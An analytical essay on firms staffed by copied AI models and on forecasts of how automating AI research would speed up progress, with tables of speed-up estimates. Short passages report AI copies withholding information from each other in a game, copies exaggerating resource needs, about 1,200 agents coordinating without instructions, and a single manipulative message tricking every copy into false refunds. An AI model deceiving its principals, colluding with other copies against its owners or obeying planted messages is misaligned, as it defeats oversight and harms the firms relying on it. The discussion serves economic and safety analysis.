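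Supervision on this scale takes a lot of computing power. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, the firm needs one supervisor for every ten workers. If the supervisor is a larger model that uses ten times as much computing power as a worker, supervision takes half of the firm's computing power. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on the central mind and get millions of hours of strategic planning. GPT-5 did an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10. At that price, $100 billion would buy 10 to 100 billion hours. Either Patel is imagining a mind thousands of times more expensive to run, or he greatly understates how much thinking the money would buy.

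The copies' knowledge would also diverge soon after they started work. If one spent its week with customers and another with chip designers, they would have the same judgement but different information, and each could promise the last thousand free chips to a different project. Patel expects frequent merging to prevent this, which assumes that the firm can combine what the copies have learned both quickly and without losing much of it. Current methods mostly achieve only one of these. Until they improve, a firm with 30,000 copied managers would still need meetings, or at least a shared record of who had promised what.

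### Employees without careers

Human employees want things their employer does not, such as higher pay, an easier job or a promotion, and the employer cannot see everything they do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and much of a firm's structure, including bonuses, audits and layers of supervision, exists to manage it. Patel expects the problem to disappear among copies of a well-chosen AI.

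Several causes of dishonesty within human firms would disappear in a firm staffed by copies. A copy draws no salary and has no career to protect. Its employer can read its working text, and can restart it from a saved state to see whether it behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being checked. But a copy still takes its immediate goal from its instructions, and a manager would probably tell a copy in charge of one project to make that project succeed, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how many chips the project needs. Even a common goal may not prevent dishonesty, since copies of o3 withheld information from each other in a game where all were told to maximise the group's revenue.

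Patel thinks the conflict between shareholders and managers would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The owners of an AI research company would be paying for work that they couldn't follow or check without asking other copies.

Copies also cannot resign and start a rival company. The "Traitorous Eight", one of Patel's examples of teams worth copying, did this in 1957 when they left the physicist William Shockley's company and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Employers would be glad to prevent such departures, but they let people pursue ideas that their boss rejected, so a company of copies would need another way to discover that its leader was wrong.

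A firm that retains its staff may still not be protected from rivals. In Ide and Talamàs's model, every firm can rent the same AI, so none has better AI workers than another. Patel expects companies to compete through private data and technology instead. In his example, General Motors could clone an engineer as good as Tesla's, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data it was trained on without stealing them.

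### Clans and superorganisms

Economists and futurists thought about copied workers before language models existed. They usually imagined emulations, which are human brains scanned in enough detail to run as software. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which employers copy the most productive people so often that most workers descend from a small number of originals. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects its members to trust each other more than they trust outsiders. He assumes that emulations keep human minds and motives. Copies of a language model may have no loyalty to each other unless training or instructions produce it.

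Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An employer might prefer such workers if, for example, it ended each copy when its task was done and started a fresh one from a trusted saved version the next morning. A copy that resisted this would be expensive to employ, so the firm would make more copies of a worker that accepted it. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, in an entry on the forum LessWrong, attribute the advantages of such groups mostly to easy duplication and the preservation of individuals with useful traits.

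In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to AI and compared the resulting groups to social insects. The argument assumes that copies differ in their willingness to cooperate, that further copies inherit this difference, and that owners compete hard enough for the difference to matter. With language models, selection would act mainly on versions of a model, since copies of one version start out the same. A developer could also train for cooperation directly.

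Shulman thinks tightly coordinated superorganisms could override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems. For a firm, the danger is that copies that cooperate well may also cooperate against their owner's wishes. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without instructions, which is a reason to take this danger seriously, although they were not a superorganism in Shulman's sense.

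### Hiring, dismissal and copied branches

In a firm of copies, the cost of filling a post is the cost of computing power. Patel therefore expects firms to put the equivalent of their best engineer in every engineering post, and to train that engineer far more thoroughly than they could afford to train a person. A $1 million course costs $100 per worker if 10,000 copies benefit from it. His prediction assumes that the best worker in one post is also the best in the others, or that a little extra training makes up the difference.

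A firm could also hire and dismiss copies within seconds. If it rents chips by the hour, dismissing a copy saves money immediately. If it owns the chips or has leased them for years, dismissing a copy saves only some electricity, so the firm would do better to give the copy another task. Such a firm can reassign its copies at once but cannot quickly change its total capacity, whereas many human firms find it easier to change the number of staff than to retrain them.

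Firms could also copy whole teams and branches. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, so they cannot reproduce what made them successful. A firm staffed by AI could open a branch elsewhere with the same workers, records and habits as the original.

Some of a branch's success comes from luck, however, which its copies would not inherit. Suppose lasting differences between branches have a variance of 1 and luck has a variance of 4. On average, only a fifth of a successful branch's lead comes from lasting quality, so copies of a branch that earned 60% more than average would earn about 12% more. A careful firm could open ten copies in different markets before opening a thousand, to learn whether the branch is good. If luck is independent across markets,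 averaging the ten results reduces its variance to 0.4, and about 71% of any remaining lead comes from lasting quality.

### Who gets the chips

A firm may not have to pay its copies salaries, but every hour one works uses chips that another copy could have used. In Ide and Talamàs's model, computing power has a price as long as there is more useful work than the chips can do, and that price equals what an AI worker would produce alone. When a copy supervises others, the firm therefore gives up what that copy could have produced alone.

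Suppose a laboratory divides 1,000 chips equally between two projects, and the last chip adds 5 units of value to one project and 1 to the other. The laboratory should move chips to the more valuable project until the last chip adds the same amount to both. A chief executive who knew these values could order the move, but the copies working on each project probably know them better. The laboratory could instead give each project a budget and charge it for each hour of chip time. The copies would then stop buying chip time once another hour was worth less to their project than its price.

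An internal market like this also needs honest bids, but a copy whose project will close if it performs badly has a reason to spend the whole budget and ask for more. Patel considers two alternatives without choosing between them. A board could use $10 billion worth of computing power to search through possible one-year plans, or the company could give more capital and computing power to departments that perform well. Either way, he agrees with Branwen that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which for an ordinary company is profit.

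A research laboratory has no such quick measure, because a good research direction may look useless for years. If it moved chips every month to whatever had produced results, it would tend to leave too few for its slowest and most original projects. Existing laboratories already face this problem on a small scale. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use roughly ten times as much computation as the typical researcher, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this is a good way to divide computation.

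### When everybody has the same judgement

Human firms often require two people to approve a large payment. Since copies tend to miss the same mistakes, a second copy's approval may add almost no protection. A company that runs on one leader's judgement has the same problem with strategy, because the copies in finance will probably approve a plan for the same reasons that the copies in planning proposed it.

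Copying also makes every weakness easier to exploit. A message that tricks one copy into issuing a false refund will probably work on all of them, whereas a swindler who deceives one human clerk has to start again with the next. A bad update would affect the whole staff at once.

A firm could reduce these risks by using another company's model for audits, or by trying each update on 1% of its copies first. Both measures would lose some of the advantages of using copies, because different models share information less easily and a gradual update leaves most of the staff a version behind. An outside model would also make some of the same mistakes.

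### Formal models of firm size

*Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) treats the structure of firms under very capable AI as an open question. Ide and Talamàs model firms that combine people and AI. In the December 2024 version, they find that "basic" AI, which knows as much as today's workers, makes firms smaller, while "advanced" AI, which knows as much as today's experts, makes them larger.

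The earlier example helps explain why. Fifty AI workers who can each solve 80% of problems solve 40 by themselves, so the rent for their chips is 40. With a human expert who can solve 95%, they solve 47.5, and the expert earns the difference of 7.5, compared with 0.95 for working alone. Such earnings draw the best human workers into expert jobs. The largest firms had depended on these workers, who rarely needed help and so let one expert support a large team. Those firms break up, and the new experts run smaller ones. Advanced AI has the opposite effect because it replaces the weakest human experts. They return to production as unusually capable workers, so the remaining experts can support larger teams.

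In this model, a firm with no people has only one agent, because a second copy could teach it nothing. Patel predicts the opposite, a giant company, but the two predictions do not really conflict, since Ide and Talamàs include only one reason for firms to exist. Their model leaves out shared records, projects too large for one worker, and staff with aims of their own. Observing real AI companies would show which omission matters most. If companies that gained thousands of agents also started doing work they used to buy from others, that would support Patel.

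There is still little evidence on the mixed firms. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which found fewer openings for entry-level office work and more for executives. This fits the model's prediction for basic AI, but advertisements do not measure the size of firms, and hiring may have changed for other reasons. Comparing countries would be a stronger test. The model implies that the same AI can be basic in a rich economy, where experts know more, and advanced in a poorer one. Firms should then shrink in the rich economy and grow in the poorer one.

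### Research teams that grow and then shrink

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory with one human leader, who supplies judgement, and a team that carries out the work. AI can do a growing share of the team's tasks at a fraction of the human cost. Each piece of work then needs fewer people, but research also becomes cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it and needs more people for the remaining tasks. Fourie proves that human headcount can rise at first, but once it starts to fall, it cannot rise again.

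The table applies Fourie's formulas to a case where an AI task costs a tenth as much as a human one and output grows with the amount of work to the power 0.6. It shows work and team members as multiples of their levels before AI.

| Share of tasks automated | Work done | Human team members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 92.6% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
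| 100% | 316 | 0 |

The team keeps growing until AI does about 93% of the tasks, then shrinks quickly. If a fifth of the tasks will always need a person, automation stops at 80% and the team stays at nearly five times its original size. The model therefore predicts that teams will shrink only in fields where almost nothing besides leadership needs a person.

At full automation, the laboratory does 316 times as much work but gets only about 32 times the output, because the leader's attention is spread over all the work. If the laboratory could also copy the leader, and a second copy added as much judgement as the first, both the work and the output would double, and nothing in the model would limit the laboratory's size. Fourie and Patel differ most on this point, since Fourie assumes that such copying is impossible and Patel assumes that it is easy. Experiments in which copies direct other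 copies on real research would be better evidence than either assumption.

Fourie looked for early effects in 36,186 preprints by 2,279 research leaders and found no detectable change in team size through 2025. This is weak evidence against the model, since few researchers had started using agents by then. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20% used coding agents regularly.

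Fourie forecasts that a team whose tasks AI can fully take over will peak in early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI immediately, or in mid-2028 if they take longer. These dates depend on a rough conversion from METR's software tasks to research, and they assume that nearly everyone eventually adopts AI. When Fourie let long-run adoption level off between 80% and 100%, only half of the simulations had a peak.

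Fourie proposes to test the forecast with author counts through 2029 in theoretical computer science and in algebra and number theory. Shorter author lists would support the prediction about people but provide little evidence about copies, because a mathematician publishes as a single author whether using one agent or a million.

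## From the number of copies to the speed of research

A laboratory that replaced each of its researchers with 900 AI copies would not do research 900 times as fast, because the copies would duplicate each other's work and have to wait for chips. Forecasters usually express these losses as exponents, which turn a large increase in labour into a smaller increase in speed. A small change in an exponent can affect the estimated speed more than a large change in the number of copies.

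### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Davidson and Houlden start their forecast at the point when a company can replace every researcher with 30 AI copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought had put the same scenario to the five researchers it interviewed. The figures match a rough calculation:

1. The company runs its copies on as much computing power as it used to train them, 10²¹ FLOP/s.
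2. A human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the AI system gets as much research done per FLOP as a brain does.
3. The chips can therefore do the work of a million people.
4. The company has 1,000 researchers, so there are 1,000 human-equivalents to replace each of them.
5. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed do the work of 900 people, which is close enough.

The chips determine only the total of about 1,000 per researcher, and splitting it equally between copies and speed is a choice. Based on projections from its spending, OpenAI's chips for running models would supply about a quarter of the 10²¹ FLOP/s in mid-2026.

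Davidson and Houlden then apply a simple economic model:

speed-up = copies^(λ × α) × speed^α

Copies and speed are multiples of today's staff and their pace. The exponent α is labour's share of software progress, and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, such as algorithms, training data and tools. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5:

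- 30 times as many researchers give 30^0.3, or 2.8.
- 30 times the speed gives 30^0.5, or 5.5.
- Together, they make software progress 15 times as fast.

Increasing speed helps more than adding copies because λ applies only to the number of copies. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power. If computing power stopped growing and software progress became 15 times as fast, AI as a whole would improve 7.5 times as fast as it does now.

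The size of the company also matters. If it had 4,000 researchers and the same chips, there would be only 250 human-equivalents per researcher. Splitting these equally between copies and speed would make software progress about 9 times as fast.

### More copies or faster ones

The same 900-fold increase in labour gives very different results depending on how the company divides it.

| Copies per researcher | Speed of each copy | Speed-up of software progress |
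|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 12 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 9 | 100 | 19 |
| 1 | 900 | 30 |

In the table, a company can trade copies for speed without losing any labour. On real chips, total output falls as copies get faster. In the measurements by Shan and colleagues, making each copy ten times faster reduced total output by a factor of 30. Starting from 900 copies per researcher at human speed, that would leave three at ten times human speed. The formula then gives a speed-up of 4.4, which is lower than the 7.7 from keeping all 900 at human speed.

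With λ = 0.6, running each copy k times faster speeds up research only if total output falls by less than a factor of k^(2/3). For a tenfold increase in speed, that limit is 4.6. Anthropic's fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, almost breaks even. On these figures, a large number of fairly slow copies is better, unless faster chips reduce the output lost to speed or λ is lower than 0.6.

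After this first step, Davidson and Houlden switch to measuring every software improvement by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. By that measure, making researchers 30 times faster is as useful as having 290 times as many of them.

### How Davidson and Houlden chose their range

The speed-up of 15 in the 30-by-30 scenario depends heavily on both exponents, and the evidence for λ is weak. A λ of 0.3 gives a speed-up of 9, and a λ of 1 gives 30. Labour's share, α, matters even more. With λ at 0.6, an α of 0.3 gives a speed-up of 5, and an α of 0.7 gives 45.

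Davidson and Houlden therefore compare the formula with several other estimates of how much faster software progress would be:

- The interviewed researchers' overall estimates average a factor of 5 for AI progress. If all of that comes from software, which now supplies half of progress, software has to go 10 times as fast.
- The same researchers' estimates for separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, multiply to a higher figure, equivalent to 28.
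- For *AI 2027*, forecasters asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. The answer was 40%, from which the forecasters derived a speed-up of 21.
- *AI 2027* also added up specific gains, such as better choice of experiments, and got a speed-up of 5 for a system that is excellent at coding but may be weaker at planning research.

The third estimate depends mostly on assumptions other than the survey answer. If every tenfold cut in computing power slowed a researcher by 40%, a 900-fold cut would leave each researcher at 22% of the normal pace. Nine hundred times the labour at that pace would speed up research about 200-fold. The forecasters' other assumptions reduce this to 21-fold.

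Davidson and Houlden think these methods may be too optimistic, because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives. For their simulations, they choose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. Each doubling within the range is equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. If computing power stopped growing, a value of 8 would make overall AI progress 4 times as fast as now, and a value of 2 would keep it at its present pace.

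All these estimates assume complete automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI before automation is complete. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already perform, which is like adding researchers. Greater capability increases the share of tasks AI can perform. A laboratory could have a million copies and still wait for people if the copies could not do some essential part of the research. The paper's model assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human-only share by a fixed percentage, which may not hold for the last and hardest tasks.

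### Separating coding from research judgement

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, treats coding and judgement as different inputs. It uses the term "research taste" for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. In simplified form:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and chips. Coding labour has an exponent (λ) of about 0.5. Chips have an exponent of 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many. The two are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so extra coding eventually stops helping if the number of chips stays fixed. The modellers are very unsure where that limit lies, and their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the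 normal pace.

Suppose coding labour grows 900-fold while the chips stay the same, and assume for this example that labour and chips start with equal weight. The growth in labour then counts as a 30-fold increase, and experiment throughput rises by a factor of 4.4, whereas Davidson and Houlden's simpler formula gives 7.7 for 900 copies at human speed.

Better research taste multiplies research effort without any parallelization penalty. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments as the median researcher. Replacing an ordinary staff with copies of such a person would raise average taste by a factor of about 3.4, since the average is slightly above the median. Combined with the 900-fold increase in coding labour, this would raise research effort by a factor of 15. The quality of the copied researcher would then matter nearly as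 much as the increase in labour.

The value of judgement is very uncertain, though. *AI 2027* had forecast a 417-fold speed-up for a system as good as the best human researcher, 83 times the figure for its superhuman coder. The newer model's estimate of the value of taste rests partly on a survey with only 12 responses. One critic doubted that the model's scale could extend far beyond human ability. On that scale, a system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 50 times as much from each experiment, and nobody knows whether experiments that good exist. The critic also thought that averaging taste across a laboratory understates the importance of the few people who set its direction.

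Taste may also be hard to improve without more experiments. Another commenter argued that researchers acquire it by seeing what works, and that it goes out of date as a field moves on. Copies could read every textbook and old experiment log, but this would be a one-time gain. If the commenter is right, a shortage of chips would limit judgement as well as throughput. However, a laboratory with abundant labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments, a possibility the model leaves out.

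### A company with fewer and slower staff

Davidson and Houlden also mention a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who start by imagining worse researchers instead of better ones. They compare three companies that each use 10 million chip-years of computing power.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
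| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median employee of a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | World's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Copies that think 50 times as fast and use 10 million chips for one year are like staff who have 50 years with 200,000 chips, because the chips seem 50 times slower to the copies. The slow company's staff, by contrast, have only a week to use an enormous number of chips.

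Greenblatt and Lifland expect the normal company to need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's progress. They argue that automating the normal company should give at least a similar gain, since it increases speed by the same factor and staff by an even larger one. Their best guess is a 20-fold speed-up. Anyone who thinks the slow company would be badly handicapped but that automation would achieve little has to explain why extra labour stops being valuable near the present size of AI companies.

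They reinforce this by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do. Today's AI companies would be to the aliens what automated AI companies would be to us. The aliens would be wrong to assume that their own research was already close to the limit, and humans may be making the same mistake.

Davidson and Houlden's formula gives similar figures, with the slow company 11 times slower than the normal one and the automated company 23 times faster, even without counting ability. This agreement is only weak support, because a formula with constant exponents already assumes the symmetry that the thought experiment depends on.

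One of the commenters' two main objections was that AI companies have adapted their methods to the present balance of staff and chips. The slow company cannot finish an ordinary large training run in a week. If the field had always worked with few people and vast numbers of chips, it would have developed training methods that finish in a day and software that chooses experiments automatically. A slow company with those methods would do much better, so its failure under present conditions exaggerates the value of labour. Greenblatt and Lifland note that computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without labour losing its value, but the commenter who raised this objection replied that the field had time to adjust.

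The other objection was that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and would become harder to manage as their number grew. The commenter thought a 10-fold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one. The reply was that even with a harsh λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would help as much as making the existing ones about 5 times faster, and the copies would also think 50 times as fast. This is a good answer if λ stays the same however many workers there are.

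### A limit on how many researchers are useful at once

Trammell challenges that condition. With a constant λ, enough copies could bring research to any speed. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software has recently doubled every three months, by their measure. According to their formula, replacing each researcher with about 50 trillion copies at human speed would cut the doubling time to ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, which cannot double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does have a ceiling for a fixed number of chips, but the ceiling rises without limit as the laboratory adds chips.

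Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. This is whatever lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. In the factory, a simulator accurate enough to replace tests on the real production line would let engineers test many changes at once. In AI research, he gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Carlini's method of splitting the compilation of Linux among 16 agents would also fit the definition. The amount of useful research effort follows a minimum rule:

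effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and the amount that current parallelization technology can use

Suppose a company of 1,000 researchers has tools that let at most 10,000 work usefully at once, however fast they work. This limit is only an illustration, because Trammell gives no such number and his rule does not treat speed separately. The next table applies the limit to Davidson and Houlden's formula.

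| Copies per researcher | Speed of each copy | Speed-up without a limit | Speed-up with at most 10,000 useful copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 900 | 30 | 30 |

The third row uses the measured trade-off for making copies ten times faster. Trading copies for speed was not worthwhile without a limit on useful copies, but with the limit it more than doubles the speed-up, because most of the 900 slow copies would have had nothing useful to do. A low limit on useful copies is therefore a strong reason to choose faster copies over more copies.

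In practice, extra copies would probably lose their value more gradually than under the minimum rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 but suggests, in a note that credits Trammell, that λ could fall as the number of AI researchers grows. Laboratories would first divide up the work that is easiest to divide, leaving less suitable tasks for later copies.

Trammell thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than a shortage of parallelization technology did. If so, historical data come mostly from conditions in which the ceiling did not matter, so they cannot show where it is. This weakens any forecast that takes λ from human research and applies it to millions of copies.

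The ceiling can also rise while the workforce grows, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The laboratory can use all its copies, and the conventional models hold.
2. It improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general. Progress still accelerates without limit, but later than in those models.
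3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Whether progress feeds on itself also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together outweigh that difficulty. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors is enough to make growth explosive within six years.

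Trammell's argument is compatible with a high ceiling. Automation could raise it sharply at the start, because copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. One reader of his article expected that copies able to exchange internal states and learn continually would eventually solve most coordination problems, leaving the sequential steps of experiments as the main constraint. Better judgement would also speed up research without more copies.

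A laboratory also cannot avoid sequential steps by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, just storing every possible version would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another minimum rule, for the step from better algorithms to better AI. Many past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms make an AI system more capable only if training has enough computing power to exploit them. A laboratory whose copies made ten years' worth of algorithmic discoveries in one year might then have to wait for more chips before its models improved by the same amount.

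### The estimates side by side

This table gives the number of copies as a multiple of the present staff. The speed-ups refer to software or algorithmic progress, except in the *AI Futures* row, which gives the pace of research.

| Source | Copies | Speed | λ | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, formula | 30 | 30 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Davidson and Houlden, range for simulations | 30 | 30 | Several methods | 2 to 32, median 8 |
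| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | 30 | 30 | Not given | 5 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Unlimited coding labour | Not separate | 0.5 | Ceiling between 2 and 201 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 50, all of top ability | 50 | No fixed value | At least 10, best guess 20 |
| Trammell | Only as many as current tools can use | Not separate | No constant value at large scale | No estimate |

The numerical estimates lie between 2 and 32, apart from the very wide range for the ceiling. They are not independent, because Davidson and Houlden used several of the others to choose their range, and Lifland worked on both *AI 2027* and the thought experiment. None of the estimates comes from observing the effect of increasing the number of AI researchers while everything else stays the same.

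### Measuring the limit

Trammell's proposed test, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on one problem for a fixed time, would measure this directly. He suggests the NanoGPT speedrun as the problem, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly investment can raise the number of agents that are useful at once.

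The effect of duplicated work is hard to separate from that of ideas getting harder to find. Measuring progress over a fixed period helps, but a large group that quickly makes the easy improvements still has to work on harder ones. Comparing 100 agents working for one day with one agent working for 100 days would help to isolate the progress lost by working in parallel. Both would have the same starting point and the same total labour, so if the single agent got further, the difference would measure that loss. Both would also need the same total computing power for experiments, or a shortage of chips could be mistaken for poor coordination.

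METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement on the same problem takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. METR wants to find the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. This comparison measures how costs rise with progress, and would not by itself show whether a thousand agents can finish sooner than ten. But the human figures would be a useful benchmark for Trammell's test.

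In the full paper behind the article, he suggests a second test that uses the history of NanoGPT records. If past improvements work independently of each other, different agents could have discovered them at the same time. If one improvement works only after another, somebody had to find them in sequence, and extra agents would have helped less.

A classification by METR (2026) seems to include records of both kinds. The seventh record, an upgrade to a newer version of the programming library PyTorch, probably depended little on the other changes. The eighteenth lowered a limit on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, which made sense only after somebody had introduced the limit. The classification covers how deep each idea was and where it came from, but not how much each improvement depended on the others. To measure that, researchers would have to test the improvements separately and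 in different combinations.

Even a good result on NanoGPT might not apply to the largest models. NanoGPT training runs are short by design, so agents can try an idea, see the result and try another many times a day. A group working on a model that takes months to train would have far fewer chances to learn from each other's results, so the most useful group size could be very different.
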